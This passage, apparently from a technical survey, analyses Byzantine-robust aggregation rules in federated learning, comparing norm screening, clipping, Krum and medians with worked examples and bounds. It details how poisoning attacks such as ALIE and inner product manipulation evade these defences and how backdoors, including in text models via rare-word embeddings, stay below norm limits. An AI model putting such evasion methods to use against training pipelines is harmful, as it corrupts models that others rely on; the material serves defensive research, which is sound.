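A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that the starting parameters matter. It multiplied a well-chosen set of them by factors from 1 to 5 and trained with one Byzantine worker among eleven. When the workers' data differed extremely, ARC improved accuracy by about 70 percentage points at a factor of 1. The gain shrank noticeably once the factor reached 4, and at 5 accuracy was only about 10% with or without ARC. Plain averaging without attackers also failed at 5, so that starting point was bad for training in general.

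### Clipping the distance to a running reference

All the rules so far measure an update's length from zero. Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measures it from a reference vector v, usually the server's output in the preceding round. The server computes

R = v + (1/m) Σ clip(gᵢ − v),

with a threshold c on the distance to v. It can repeat the calculation several times in a round, using each result as the next reference.

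In the seven-update example, suppose v is (1, 0) and c is 0.5. All five honest updates are within 0.5 of v, so the server doesn't clip them, and their differences from v cancel out. Each Byzantine update can move the average by at most 0.5/7, whether it is (−0.9, 0) or (−10, 0). The result is about (0.86, 0), which is much closer to the correct answer than the result of any earlier rule under the quiet attack. If the honest updates stay the same and the attack continues, the output settles at (0.8, 0).

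The threshold now has to match the spread of the honest updates rather than their length, which helps when workers agree closely on a long gradient. But the method depends on a good reference. With v = (0, 0), the same threshold clips every honest update, and the first result under the quiet attack is about (0.21, 0). Repeating the calculation moves the reference closer to the honest updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, with one, three or five repetitions, and found that the final accuracy was very stable. A threshold of 1,000 hardly ever clips updates of ordinary length, and when nothing is clipped the server computes a plain average. The good accuracy at that setting therefore suggests that plain averaging would also have survived the attacks in the test.

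They pair centred clipping with worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging reduces sampling noise, which brings honest updates closer together. They also proved that an algorithm cannot reach arbitrary accuracy if its result stays the same when the workers' updates are shuffled in each round, so the method needs some record of which worker sent what. Xu and colleagues warn that when data differ across workers, the running averages drift apart, which weakens the aggregation.

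*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that gives each worker its own reference vector. The method clips the difference between the worker's running average and this reference, then applies a robust rule to the vectors the server has built up. Workers with different data can therefore keep sending different gradients without the server permanently shortening them.

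This method clips updates to protect privacy. Without privacy noise, Islamov and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, which disables clipping, and the error floor still matches the known lower bound up to constants. ARC's large gains in experiments therefore do not appear in the worst-case floors, which are of the same order with and without clipping.

### When most of the sampled workers are Byzantine

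In large systems the server often contacts only a random sample of workers in each round. Byzantine workers can form a majority of a sample even if they are few overall. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server samples five, they form a majority in about 5% of rounds. No robust rule can identify the honest minority in such a round, and one arbitrarily long output can ruin the model. Screening and norm-cap filtering fail too, because every update in the sample may be huge.

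Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, presents a method that survives these rounds, which he and his co-authors first published in 2023. The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, a small sample of workers sends only the change in their gradients since the preceding round, and the server:

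1. clips each change at a threshold proportional to the length of the model's last step, a·‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖;
2. combines the clipped changes with a robust rule;
3. adds the result to its running estimate.

If each honest worker's loss is L-smooth, its gradient changes by at most L times the length of the step. The server therefore never shortens an honest, uncompressed change if the threshold is a times the step length and a is at least L. For example, if the last step was 0.01 long and L is 10, a threshold of 0.1 is enough. Even a sample made up entirely of Byzantine workers can then shift the estimate by only about 0.1, if the robust rule's output is no longer than its longest input. As training settles down, the steps get shorter, which reduces the damage Byzantine workers can do per round.

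Errors in the running estimate could still build up over many rounds, so in each round there is a small probability that the server contacts a larger sample and rebuilds the estimate from full gradients. It does not clip these, so the larger sample has to be big enough to keep Byzantine workers in the minority. The small samples used in ordinary rounds do not need an honest majority, and Malinovskii proves convergence even when they contain a single worker. Earlier methods for partial participation assumed that each sample contained more workers than there were Byzantine workers in the whole system.

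## Attacks that stay below the norm threshold

A Byzantine worker can get past norm-based screening by keeping its update about as short as the honest ones, whatever direction the update points. Researchers test aggregation rules with a handful of standard attacks, and each attack's effect on screening depends largely on the length of its updates.

### Five standard attacks

| Attack | What each Byzantine worker sends | Length |
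|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | its own gradient reversed, sometimes enlarged | same as an honest update, or longer |
| Label flipping | the gradient computed on false labels | depends on how well the model fits the data |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | −ε times the average honest update | ε times the length of that average |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | the average honest update, with every entry shifted by z standard deviations | close to that of a typical honest update when z is about 1 |
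| Norm-confusing fault | its own gradient reversed and rescaled | equal to the (f + 1)th longest honest update |

Gupta and colleagues tested a sign-flipping attack in which the reversed gradients keep their length, so the server discards honest and Byzantine updates in roughly equal proportion. With 8 Byzantine workers among 40, the aggregate is about 0.6 of the true gradient, the same as under plain averaging. Zhou and colleagues reversed the gradients and also doubled their length, which makes the attack easy to screen out unless the lengths of honest gradients vary a lot.

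Label flipping resembles sign flipping at first, but less so as the model trains. In a logistic spam filter, the gradient for one email x is (p − y)x, where p is the model's estimated probability of spam and y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. Once the model rates a spam email at p = 0.9, the honest gradient is −0.1x and the flipped one is 0.9x, nine times as long, so the attackers become easier to detect as the model improves. But if the attackers push the model towards the false labels, the honest gradients become longer and the server discards them. This feedback may explain why screening got so much worse in Zhou and colleagues' spam test when the number of Byzantine workers rose from six to seven.

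Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, designed inner product manipulation to defeat Krum and the coordinate-wise median. They argued that a rule must do more than keep its output within some distance of the true gradient, because the loss falls only if the output points in a descent direction. As training converges, the gradient approaches zero, and even a small error can then reverse the step. Zhou and colleagues ran this attack with ε = 0.5 and ε = 50. Norm screening stops the attack at ε = 50, but at ε = 0.5 the malicious update is shorter than a typical honest one and so usually passes.

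Gupta and colleagues designed the norm-confusing fault specifically to attack their own rule. If all f Byzantine updates have the length of the (f + 1)th longest honest one, the f longest updates, which the server discards, are all honest. The attack is close to the best possible, since Byzantine updates of equal length all pass the filter only if they are no longer than the fth longest honest update.

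### How much progress a short update costs

Suppose that all honest workers send the same gradient g and all Byzantine workers send −εg, where ε is between 0 and 1. The case ε = 1 is the reversal calculation behind the one-third limit, and the same count works for any smaller ε. The server keeps all αm Byzantine updates and (1 − α − β)m honest ones, so the average is

R = ((1 − β − α − εα)/(1 − β)) g.

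Setting ε = 0 gives the result for silent attackers. The table shows R as a multiple of g.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, α = β = 10% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Screening, α = β = 20% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Screening, α = β = 30% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Plain average, α = 30% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

When β = α, each Byzantine update reduces the sum by (1 + ε)g, because it adds −εg and causes the screening to discard an honest update that would have added g. At ε = 0, the entire loss comes from discarding honest updates.

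Attackers therefore also gain little by fine-tuning a very small ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both IPM and ALIE as the honest average plus a multiple of an attack vector, and uses ε = 0.1 for IPM in its experiments. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, screening would leave 0.73 of the gradient, compared with 0.75 if the attackers sent zeros.

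### Why noise and high dimension help the attacker

Sampling noise makes honest updates longer than the true gradient, so attackers can use an ε well above 1 and still pass the norm screen. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each entry, and the true gradient has length 0.1. The noise in one honest update then has length about √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1, ten times the length of the gradient. Nearly all honest updates have length about 1.005.

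Suppose 10 of 50 workers are Byzantine, β = α, and each Byzantine worker sends a vector of length 1 that points directly against the gradient. This is the attack above with ε = 10. The server keeps all ten vectors. The honest noise largely cancels in the average, so the update is about 1 − 11 × 0.25 = −1.75 times the true gradient. The model therefore moves in the wrong direction, almost twice as far as it should have moved in the right one.

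With β = α, the step reverses direction once ε exceeds (1 − 2α)/α. This means ε must exceed 3 when 20% of workers are Byzantine, 8 when 10% are, and 18 when 5% are.

Attackers can also concentrate all the change that the norm threshold allows in one parameter. In the same example, each of them copies the honest average everywhere except in one entry, which it changes by about 0.995. After screening, that entry of the average is off by about 0.25, or 250 times the standard deviation of an honest worker's noise. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, called this room for manoeuvre the attacker's leeway. *Cronus* (2019) explains that their attack on Krum works because small disagreements in each of d entries add up to a distance of order √d, and an attacker can put all of that distance into a single entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues'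 rule, Bulyan, adds a check on each entry and reduces the leeway to order 1/√d. *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) limits the sum of the absolute entries, but acknowledges that some Byzantine workers can stay within this limit, so it also counts how many entries of each update are outliers.

The ALIE attack, from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), avoids norm screening by spreading the change over every entry of the gradient. The attackers estimate each entry's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and all send μ shifted by zσ. They choose z so that enough honest workers lie even farther out to make the Byzantine value look ordinary. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, two honest workers have to lie beyond the shifted value, so the attackers set z = 1.75, the point below which 96% of a normal distribution falls.

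Norm screening checks only an update's total length. If the ALIE shift is unrelated to the gradient's direction, the squared length of an ALIE update is about the squared length of the gradient plus z² times the total noise variance. For an honest update, the factor z² is 1. Honest lengths barely vary in a large model, so an ALIE update passes the screen only if z is at most about 1. Honest lengths vary more in a small model, such as the one Zhou and colleagues trained, which had only a few dozen parameters. They concluded that z = 1.5 probably got past the screen, because screening did slightly worse than plain averaging, and that z = 3 did not.

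Baruch and colleagues point out that when all workers draw data from one distribution, ALIE attackers do not need to see honest gradients, because they can estimate μ and σ from the gradients of the machines they control. Attackers could estimate the lengths of honest gradients the same way and mount a rough version of the norm-confusing fault. Harder tasks also give attackers more room, because honest workers' gradients differ more.

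### Small errors that repeat

A shift too small to notice in one round can do great damage if it points the same way every round. For example, suppose the loss is flat along one of many parameters, so the true gradient there is 0. Honest workers report 0 plus noise with standard deviation 1. Eight of the 40 workers are Byzantine and always report 0.5. The screen accepts their updates and those of 24 honest workers.

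In a single round the attack biases the average by 8 × 0.5/32 = 0.125, less than the average's noise of √24/32 ≈ 0.15. But the bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with its square root. After 100 rounds the accumulated bias is about 8 times the accumulated noise, and after 10,000 rounds about 80 times. If the loss curves upward, the honest gradients pull the parameter back toward the minimum, and it settles where their pull balances the bias. The flatter the curve, the farther that point is from the minimum.

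Baruch and colleagues tested how sensitive training is to such a shift by applying it to all the workers with no defence in place. Shifting every value by half a standard deviation lowered a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0%, and a CIFAR-10 model's from 59.6% to 28.4%. With fewer attackers the average shifts less, but screening magnifies the shift. If 12 of 51 workers shift every entry by one standard deviation, the plain average moves by 0.24 standard deviations. If all 12 attackers pass the screen and β = α, they make up 12 of the 39 remaining workers, and the screened average moves by 0.31 standard deviations.

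A better rule for combining one round's updates cannot remove this problem. The theorem in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* about rules that ignore which worker sent what also puts a number on the damage. Given enough Byzantine workers, there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

ασ²/λ,

where σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. The theorem covers norm-based screening, since the server ranks each round's updates afresh.

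### Backdoors within a norm limit

Some attackers plant a backdoor instead of trying to slow training. The model then misbehaves on inputs they choose but works normally on everything else, so the server measures no drop in accuracy.

A backdoor can stay within a norm limit for two reasons. It affects few inputs, so it may need only a small change to the model. Also, if honest workers hold little or no data of that kind, their gradients do little or nothing to reverse the change, so the attacker can build it up over many rounds. The rare word in the spam filter example was vulnerable for the same reason.

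Early attacks were conspicuous because they tried to take over the model quickly. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who multiply their update by a boost factor so that, even after averaging, it replaces the whole model in one round. They trained a digit classifier on data from 3,383 people, with 30 devices in each round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Honest updates mostly had norms below 2. When the server clipped all updates to a norm of at most 3, the attack largely failed and performance on the main task hardly suffered. A limit of 5 was enough only when the server also added a little random noise to the updates.

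This result favours norm limits, even though Sun and colleagues let the attacker know the limit. Ranking the 30 updates by length and discarding the longest three would have been stricter still, with a cutoff near 2 in most rounds. But Sun and colleagues also expected better attacks, such as updates crafted to do the most harm within the limit, or plans that span several rounds.

Other early results were less encouraging. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), norm limits and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that under a norm limit, backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time in a model trained on Reddit comments and 43% of the time in one trained on tweets. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and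 Gradient Ensembling* (2022) cites Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that norm clipping works against most poisoning attacks, but describes one that mostly evades it. The attackers change only the model's internal representations of rare words. At the tightest limit that did not harm normal performance, the backdoor ended up almost as effective as with no limit. Tighter limits weakened it but also harmed performance on the main task.

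Limits based on the other updates, as in screening, fare no better against newer attacks. In the experiments of *FTA* (2023), the server set aside the longest and shortest updates in each round, averaged the lengths of the rest and clipped every update to that average. This weakened earlier backdoor attacks on three image datasets but failed on a fourth, a set of handwritten characters. Honest updates there were about four times as long as on one of the other three, which raised the limit and let the attackers send longer updates too. *FTA* also introduces an attack that uses a flexible trigger instead of a fixed one. This attack needs much shorter updates and still reached a success rate above 98% on the fourth dataset.

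Baruch and colleagues planted a backdoor using even smaller deviations, keeping each entry of the Byzantine updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. An update that close to the mean usually has a smaller norm than an honest one, so norm-based screening would keep it. They tested the attack on digit classifiers trained under three robust aggregation rules, which did not include norm-based screening. With 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, the classifiers misread nearly every image with a small bright square in one corner, while their overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

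### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

The main reply to hidden attacks is to give the server some memory. Honest noise changes from round to round, so it cancels out when the server averages one worker's gradients over many rounds. A deliberate bias does not cancel. In the version that Gupta and colleagues proposed, the server keeps a running average for each worker,

hᵢ ← w hᵢ + (1 − w) gᵢ,

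and ranks and averages the vectors hᵢ instead of the latest gradients gᵢ. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a larger w gives a longer memory.

If the true gradient changes slowly, the noise variance of hᵢ settles at (1 − w)/(1 + w) times that of gᵢ. With w = 0.6 it falls to a quarter, the same reduction as from batches four times as large, without extra gradient computation. Honest vectors become shorter, which lowers the norm cutoff, so the attackers' vectors must also be shorter to pass. In the example with a million parameters, w = 0.9 reduces the length of honest vectors from about 1.005 to 0.25. The result is then about 0.12 times the true gradient instead of −1.75 times, so the ten attackers can no longer reverse the step. With w = 0.99 the result is about 0.44 times the true gradient.

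Gupta and colleagues tested averaging on LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with the MNIST handwritten digits. They used 40 workers, 8 or 10 of them Byzantine, all with the norm-confusing fault. Without averaging, screening converged slowly with 10 attackers. With averaging, the loss was lower after the same number of rounds, and the largest averaging weights helped most. Averaging increased the time per round from about 0.61 to 0.73 seconds. It also improved two other rules, the median of means and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The server has to store one extra vector per worker, or about 17 million numbers in total for this network.

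The workers can also do the averaging themselves, as in the worker momentum used with centred clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule drives the error towards zero. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves the same under its own robustness condition, using the fact that honest workers' momentum vectors draw closer together as training goes on. In that paper's experiments, robust rules and momentum each did poorly alone against some attacks and worked best together. Neither theorem covers norm-based screening, because both require a rule that returns identical honest inputs unchanged. The bound for screening still suggests that averaging helps, because its error floor is proportional to the square of Δ, the largest honest deviation, and averaging reduces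 the noise in Δ.

Later work has refined this idea. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies the averaging twice, which roughly halves the remaining noise variance when the memory is long. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to the workers' momentum vectors in a newer kind of optimiser.

Averaging over many steps, however, mixes in gradients from old parameter values, so the average lags behind the model. It does not prevent shrinkage, which occurs even without noise. With 8 norm-confusing workers out of 40, perfect averaging would still leave only half the true gradient, and with 10 only a third. Averaging also fails to remove differences between workers' data, and it does not target backdoors, which depend on a consistent bias and not on noise.

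*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows how to redesign ALIE and IPM to get past centred clipping combined with worker momentum. The server broadcasts its latest aggregate to every worker, and the attackers use it to place their updates where clipping has little effect.

*Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Momentum Screening, which retains worker momentum but screens vectors by their distance from one another instead of by their norm. The server keeps a vector only if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance τ of it, and it does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine. If the honest workers all send g, a Byzantine −εg lies (1 + ε)‖g‖ away from them, so the server removes it whenever τ < (1 + ε)‖g‖, however small ε is. The threshold τ must still be large enough to admit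 honest workers with unusual data, and once the gradient is small compared with τ, reversed updates pass this test as well.

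## Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median on the same updates

The update (−0.9, 0) gets past a norm screen because it is short, but it lies far from the five honest updates, which cluster around (1, 0). Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all compare updates by position, so this attack barely affects them. They do worse than screening in other situations, mainly when the honest updates are spread out.

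### Krum and Multi-Krum

The plain average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates. Blanchard and colleagues considered a rule where the server picks the worker's update with the smallest such total, and showed that two colluding workers can defeat this rule. In the seven-update example, one attacker sends (−65, 0) and the other sends (−10, 0). The average of all seven is then (−10, 0), so the server picks the second attacker's update.

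Krum closes this gap by leaving distant updates out of the total:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the m − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score.

With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, each score uses three neighbours. Under the quiet attack the scores are:

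| Update | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.14 |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.22 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.44 |
| (−0.9, 0), sent twice | 6.58 each |

Krum returns (1, 0), the right answer. The two Byzantine updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's neighbour list must also include two honest updates, which are far away. The condition m > 2f + 2 ensures that Byzantine updates can never fill each other's neighbour lists.

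The proof also depends on the number of neighbours. For each honest update there are m − f − 1 other honest updates, one more than the number of neighbours, so at least one is left out. Any Byzantine update among the neighbours is therefore at least as close as the one left out. If Krum picks a Byzantine update, that update's score is no higher than any honest score, so the distances between honest updates limit how far it can be from them.

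Krum returns one worker's update with all of its noise. Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging several updates. Blanchard and colleagues run Krum q times, removing the chosen update each time, and average the q chosen updates. They also mention a version that needs less computation, which computes the scores once and averages the q updates with the lowest scores, but they leave its robustness as an open question. On the seven updates, averaging the five with the lowest scores gives (1, 0).

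### The geometric median

The geometric median is robust because it minimises the total distance to the updates rather than the total squared distance. Each update pulls the median towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is, and the median lies where these pulls cancel. An attacker can therefore choose the direction of its pull but cannot strengthen it by sending a longer vector.

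The geometric median has no general formula, so servers approximate it, usually with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm starts from some point and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the updates, weighting each update by one over its distance from the current point. A smoothed version avoids dividing by zero when the point lands on an update. Under the quiet attack, the first pass from the plain average (0.46, 0) gives (0.72, 0), and the second gives (0.85, 0.01). The passes converge to about (0.91, 0.06), which is 0.10 from the correct answer. If the attackers send (−10, 0) instead, the result is the same to two decimal places.

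*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) divides the workers into k groups, averages the updates within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. This is the plain average when there is one group and the ordinary geometric median when each worker is its own group. Larger groups reduce the noise in each average, but a single Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole group's average, so k must be more than 2f to tolerate f Byzantine workers.

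Computing the geometric median approximately adds an error proportional to the norm of the longest input, which an attacker controls. Chen and colleagues therefore discard group averages whose norm exceeds a fixed threshold before computing the median. The geometric median is one of the main alternatives to norm screening, but this version also uses a norm screen.

### The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean

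The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each of the d entries separately. The first entries of the seven updates, sorted, are −0.9, −0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.2, so their median is 0.9. The median of the second entries is 0, so the server returns (0.9, 0).

With β = 2/7, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the two smallest and two largest values in each entry. It averages the remaining 0.9, 0.9 and 1 in the first entry and returns (0.93, 0). Neither result changes if the attackers send (−10, 0).

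The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can both return a vector that is not near any worker's update. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so training stops even though every update is nonzero. The geometric median is the same as the average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

### What each rule compares, and what attackers can exploit

Norm-based screening uses only the length of each worker's update. With 50 workers, it compares 50 lengths, while Krum uses the 1,225 distances between pairs of updates. The geometric median uses the directions from a central point to the updates, and the coordinate-wise rules use the order of the workers' values in each coordinate.

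If every update shifts by the same vector, the output of Krum, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean shifts by that vector too. How these rules combine the updates therefore depends only on the differences between updates. When more than half of the workers are honest and send the same vector, the medians return it exactly, and so does Krum if m > 2f + 2, but norm-based screening may not.

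But attackers can still hide in the differences between honest workers. The earlier example with a million parameters shows how much room these can give. It has 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, honest noise of length 1 and a true gradient of length 0.1. Two honest updates are a squared distance of about 2 apart. Ten identical Byzantine updates at distance s from the honest average are a squared distance of 1 + s² from each honest one. Krum uses 38 neighbours here:

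- An honest update has 38 honest neighbours, so its score is 38 × 2 = 76.
- A Byzantine update has nine accomplices at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours, so its score is 29(1 + s²).

The Byzantine score is lower whenever s is below about 1.27. If the attackers choose s = 1.25 and point directly against the gradient, Krum returns a vector with a component of 0.1 − 1.25 = −1.15 along the gradient. The table compares this with the damage that attacks tailored to the other rules can do. For the two coordinate-wise rules, it assumes the gradient is spread evenly over its entries.

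| Rule | Output along the gradient, as a multiple of the true gradient |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | −1.6 |
| Norm-based screening | −1.75 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 40 updates | −2.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −2.2 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 20% | −3.2 |
| Krum | −11.5 |

Every rule moves the model in the wrong direction, and screening is one of the least bad. Krum does worst because it returns a single Byzantine vector without averaging in any honest ones. The ten Byzantine updates shift the geometric median by about 0.26, where the 40 honest updates balance them.

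Ten very low values in an entry move the coordinate-wise median from about the 20th lowest of the 40 honest values to about the 15th. This shift is about 0.3 standard deviations, but over a million entries the shifts add up to a vector of length 0.3. The ALIE attack exploits the same weakness.

None of these rules uses information from past rounds, so an attacker can also succeed against them by repeating a small bias across rounds, as Xu and colleagues note for Krum.

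### When honest workers disagree

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show that Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can fail even with no attacker. Suppose 26 honest workers send −1 and 25 send 1. The average is about −0.02, but all three rules return −1. Screening by norm that discards ten updates returns −0.27 at worst, which happens if all ten are 1s. This is possible because all the updates have the same norm.

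Attackers can create the same imbalance in balanced data with what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack. The Byzantine workers all pick one honest worker and copy its update in every round. The server cannot filter out the copies, because each one is identical to an honest update.

Suppose four honest workers send (2, 1), four other honest workers send (−2, 1), and two Byzantine workers copy (2, 1). The correct aggregate is the honest workers' mean, (0, 1).

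| Rule | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.4, 1) | 0.4 |
| Norm-based screening, β = 20% | (0, 1) to (1, 1), depending on ties | 0 to 1 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 20% | (0.67, 1) | 0.67 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 8 updates | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Krum | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Geometric median | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 2 |

The three rules at the bottom follow the apparent majority and ignore the other four workers. Screening has a smaller error because it averages the updates it keeps. In this example, no pair of Byzantine updates, copied or not, can move the screened average more than about 1.12 from (0, 1).

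This example favours screening because the honest updates are all equally long. In the earlier spam filter example, three of 100 workers had seen a rare word, two Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, and screening moved the word's weight the wrong way. On that parameter alone, Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all return zero, since 95 workers send zero. The attack does no damage, but under these rules the model would not learn the word even without attackers. The trimmed mean with β = 2% works best here because it drops the two Byzantine values and only two of the three informed ones, so the remaining informed worker moves the weight in the right direction.

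Lopsided noise causes a similar bias. In the earlier example, ten honest workers have such noise and the true mean is 1, but the median is almost always 0. On average, trimming one value from each end gives 0.44 and screening gives 0.39.

### What each paper assumes

Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient g, with noise of typical length √d·σ, where σ² is the average variance per entry. They prove that Krum's expected output points in a useful direction if m > 2f + 2 and

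η(m, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where η(m, f)² = 2(m − f + (f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1))/(m − 2f − 2)). This η is not the step size. With 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, it is about 19.6, so the noise must be shorter than about 5% of the gradient. In the million-parameter example, the noise is ten times as long as the gradient. To meet the condition, workers would need batches nearly 40,000 times larger.

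Training under Krum reaches a region where the gradient norm is below η√d·σ, and the theorem does not guarantee further progress. At a fixed Byzantine fraction, η grows in proportion to the number of workers, so adding workers weakens the guarantee.

Chen and colleagues assume a strongly convex, smooth population loss and independent data from one distribution, whose gradients rarely take extreme values. The set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round. The central lemma concerns the geometric median alone. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the updates lie within Δ of some vector S, and α is below one half, the geometric median lies within

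(2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)) Δ

of S. For α = 20% the factor is 2.67. The corresponding bound for screening with β = α is 0.5‖S‖ + Δ, so the geometric median has the better guarantee only if Δ is less than 0.3‖S‖. This is plausible early in training, when gradients are long. Near the minimum S shrinks and Δ usually does not, so screening then has the smaller bound.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with their full algorithm, the distance to the minimum shrinks geometrically to an error floor of order √(dα/n) when f ≥ 1. Yin and colleagues point out that the best possible dependence on α is α/√n, whereas this floor scales as √α/√n. When 1% of the workers are Byzantine, the two differ by a factor of ten.

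Yin and colleagues analyse both coordinate-wise rules on independent data from one distribution. For the median, they require the variance and the skewness of the gradients to be bounded, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For the trimmed mean they require the stronger sub-exponential condition, and the server must set β to at least α. Ignoring the number of parameters and logarithmic factors, the errors are:

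- α/√n + 1/√(mn) + 1/n for the median
- β/√n + 1/√(mn) for the trimmed mean

The extra 1/n term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. It matters little once each worker has at least as many data points as there are workers.

The theorem for the median has another restriction, which concerns the number of workers. It requires

α + √(d·log(1 + mnL̂D)/((1 − α)m)) + 0.47·S/√n < ½,

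where L̂ is a smoothness constant, D is the diameter of the parameter space and S here is the bound on skewness. The square root alone is below one half only if m exceeds four times d multiplied by the logarithm. The theorem therefore covers models with far fewer parameters than there are workers, which excludes neural networks. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition.

### Robustness coefficients

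*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares the rules without assumptions about the data. It proves upper bounds on the robustness coefficient κ, and the table lists them alongside the lower bound for any rule.

| Rule | Proven κ | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(m − 2f) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, β = α | 6 · (f/(m − 2f)) · (m − f)/(m − 2f) | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
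| Geometric median | 4 · ((m − f)/(m − 2f))² | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 · ((m − f)/(m − 2f))² | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6 · (m − f)/(m − 2f) | 6.8 | 8 | 18 |

Only the trimmed mean's coefficient κ falls to zero as the Byzantine fraction does. Consider a case where half of the honest workers send 1, the other half send −1, and a single Byzantine worker sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1, but Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median all return 1. Their κ is therefore at least 1, however many honest workers there are.

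These bounds are tighter than those in older analyses. With 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, κ = 8 limits Krum's distance from the honest average to about 2.8 typical noise lengths, compared with the factor of 19.6 in the original theorem. The bounds for the coordinate-wise rules also do not grow with d, unlike earlier ones.

The proof for Krum also covers the faster version of Multi-Krum, which averages the q updates with the lowest scores, for any q up to m − f. The average of the q lowest scores is at most the average score of the m − f honest updates, and the proof needs only this bound. The distance from the output to the honest mean is then at most the average distance of the chosen updates from that mean, so the same κ applies. This answers the question that Blanchard and colleagues left open, though for κ rather than for their own resilience condition.

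Screening has no finite κ. Allouah and colleagues also write that CGE, another name for screening, cannot guarantee convergence even with homogeneous data. That is too strong for exact gradients, because screening converges when the honest gradients are identical and fewer than one third of the workers are Byzantine.

### Mixing and bucketing

A server can reduce the variation among honest workers' updates by averaging some updates before it applies a robust rule. There are two main ways to do this.

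Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours, m − f updates in all. This step failed to repair screening. On the seven updates under the quiet attack, it turns each honest update into (1, 0) and each Byzantine one into (0.2, −0.04). Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean then all return exactly (1, 0).

In the mimic example, the six copies of (2, 1) become (1, 1) and the four copies of (−2, 1) become (0, 1). Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median now return (1, 1), which halves their error. The trimmed mean still returns (0.67, 1).

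Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

(8f/(m − f)) · (κ + 1).

For a rule with a bounded κ, this shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction, as the lower bound does. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the result optimal, but the constant is large. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the formula gives Krum a coefficient of 18 with mixing, compared with 8 without it. For Krum and the two medians, the formula gives a lower coefficient with mixing only when fewer than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, and the two examples suggest that mixing usually helps more than the formula guarantees.

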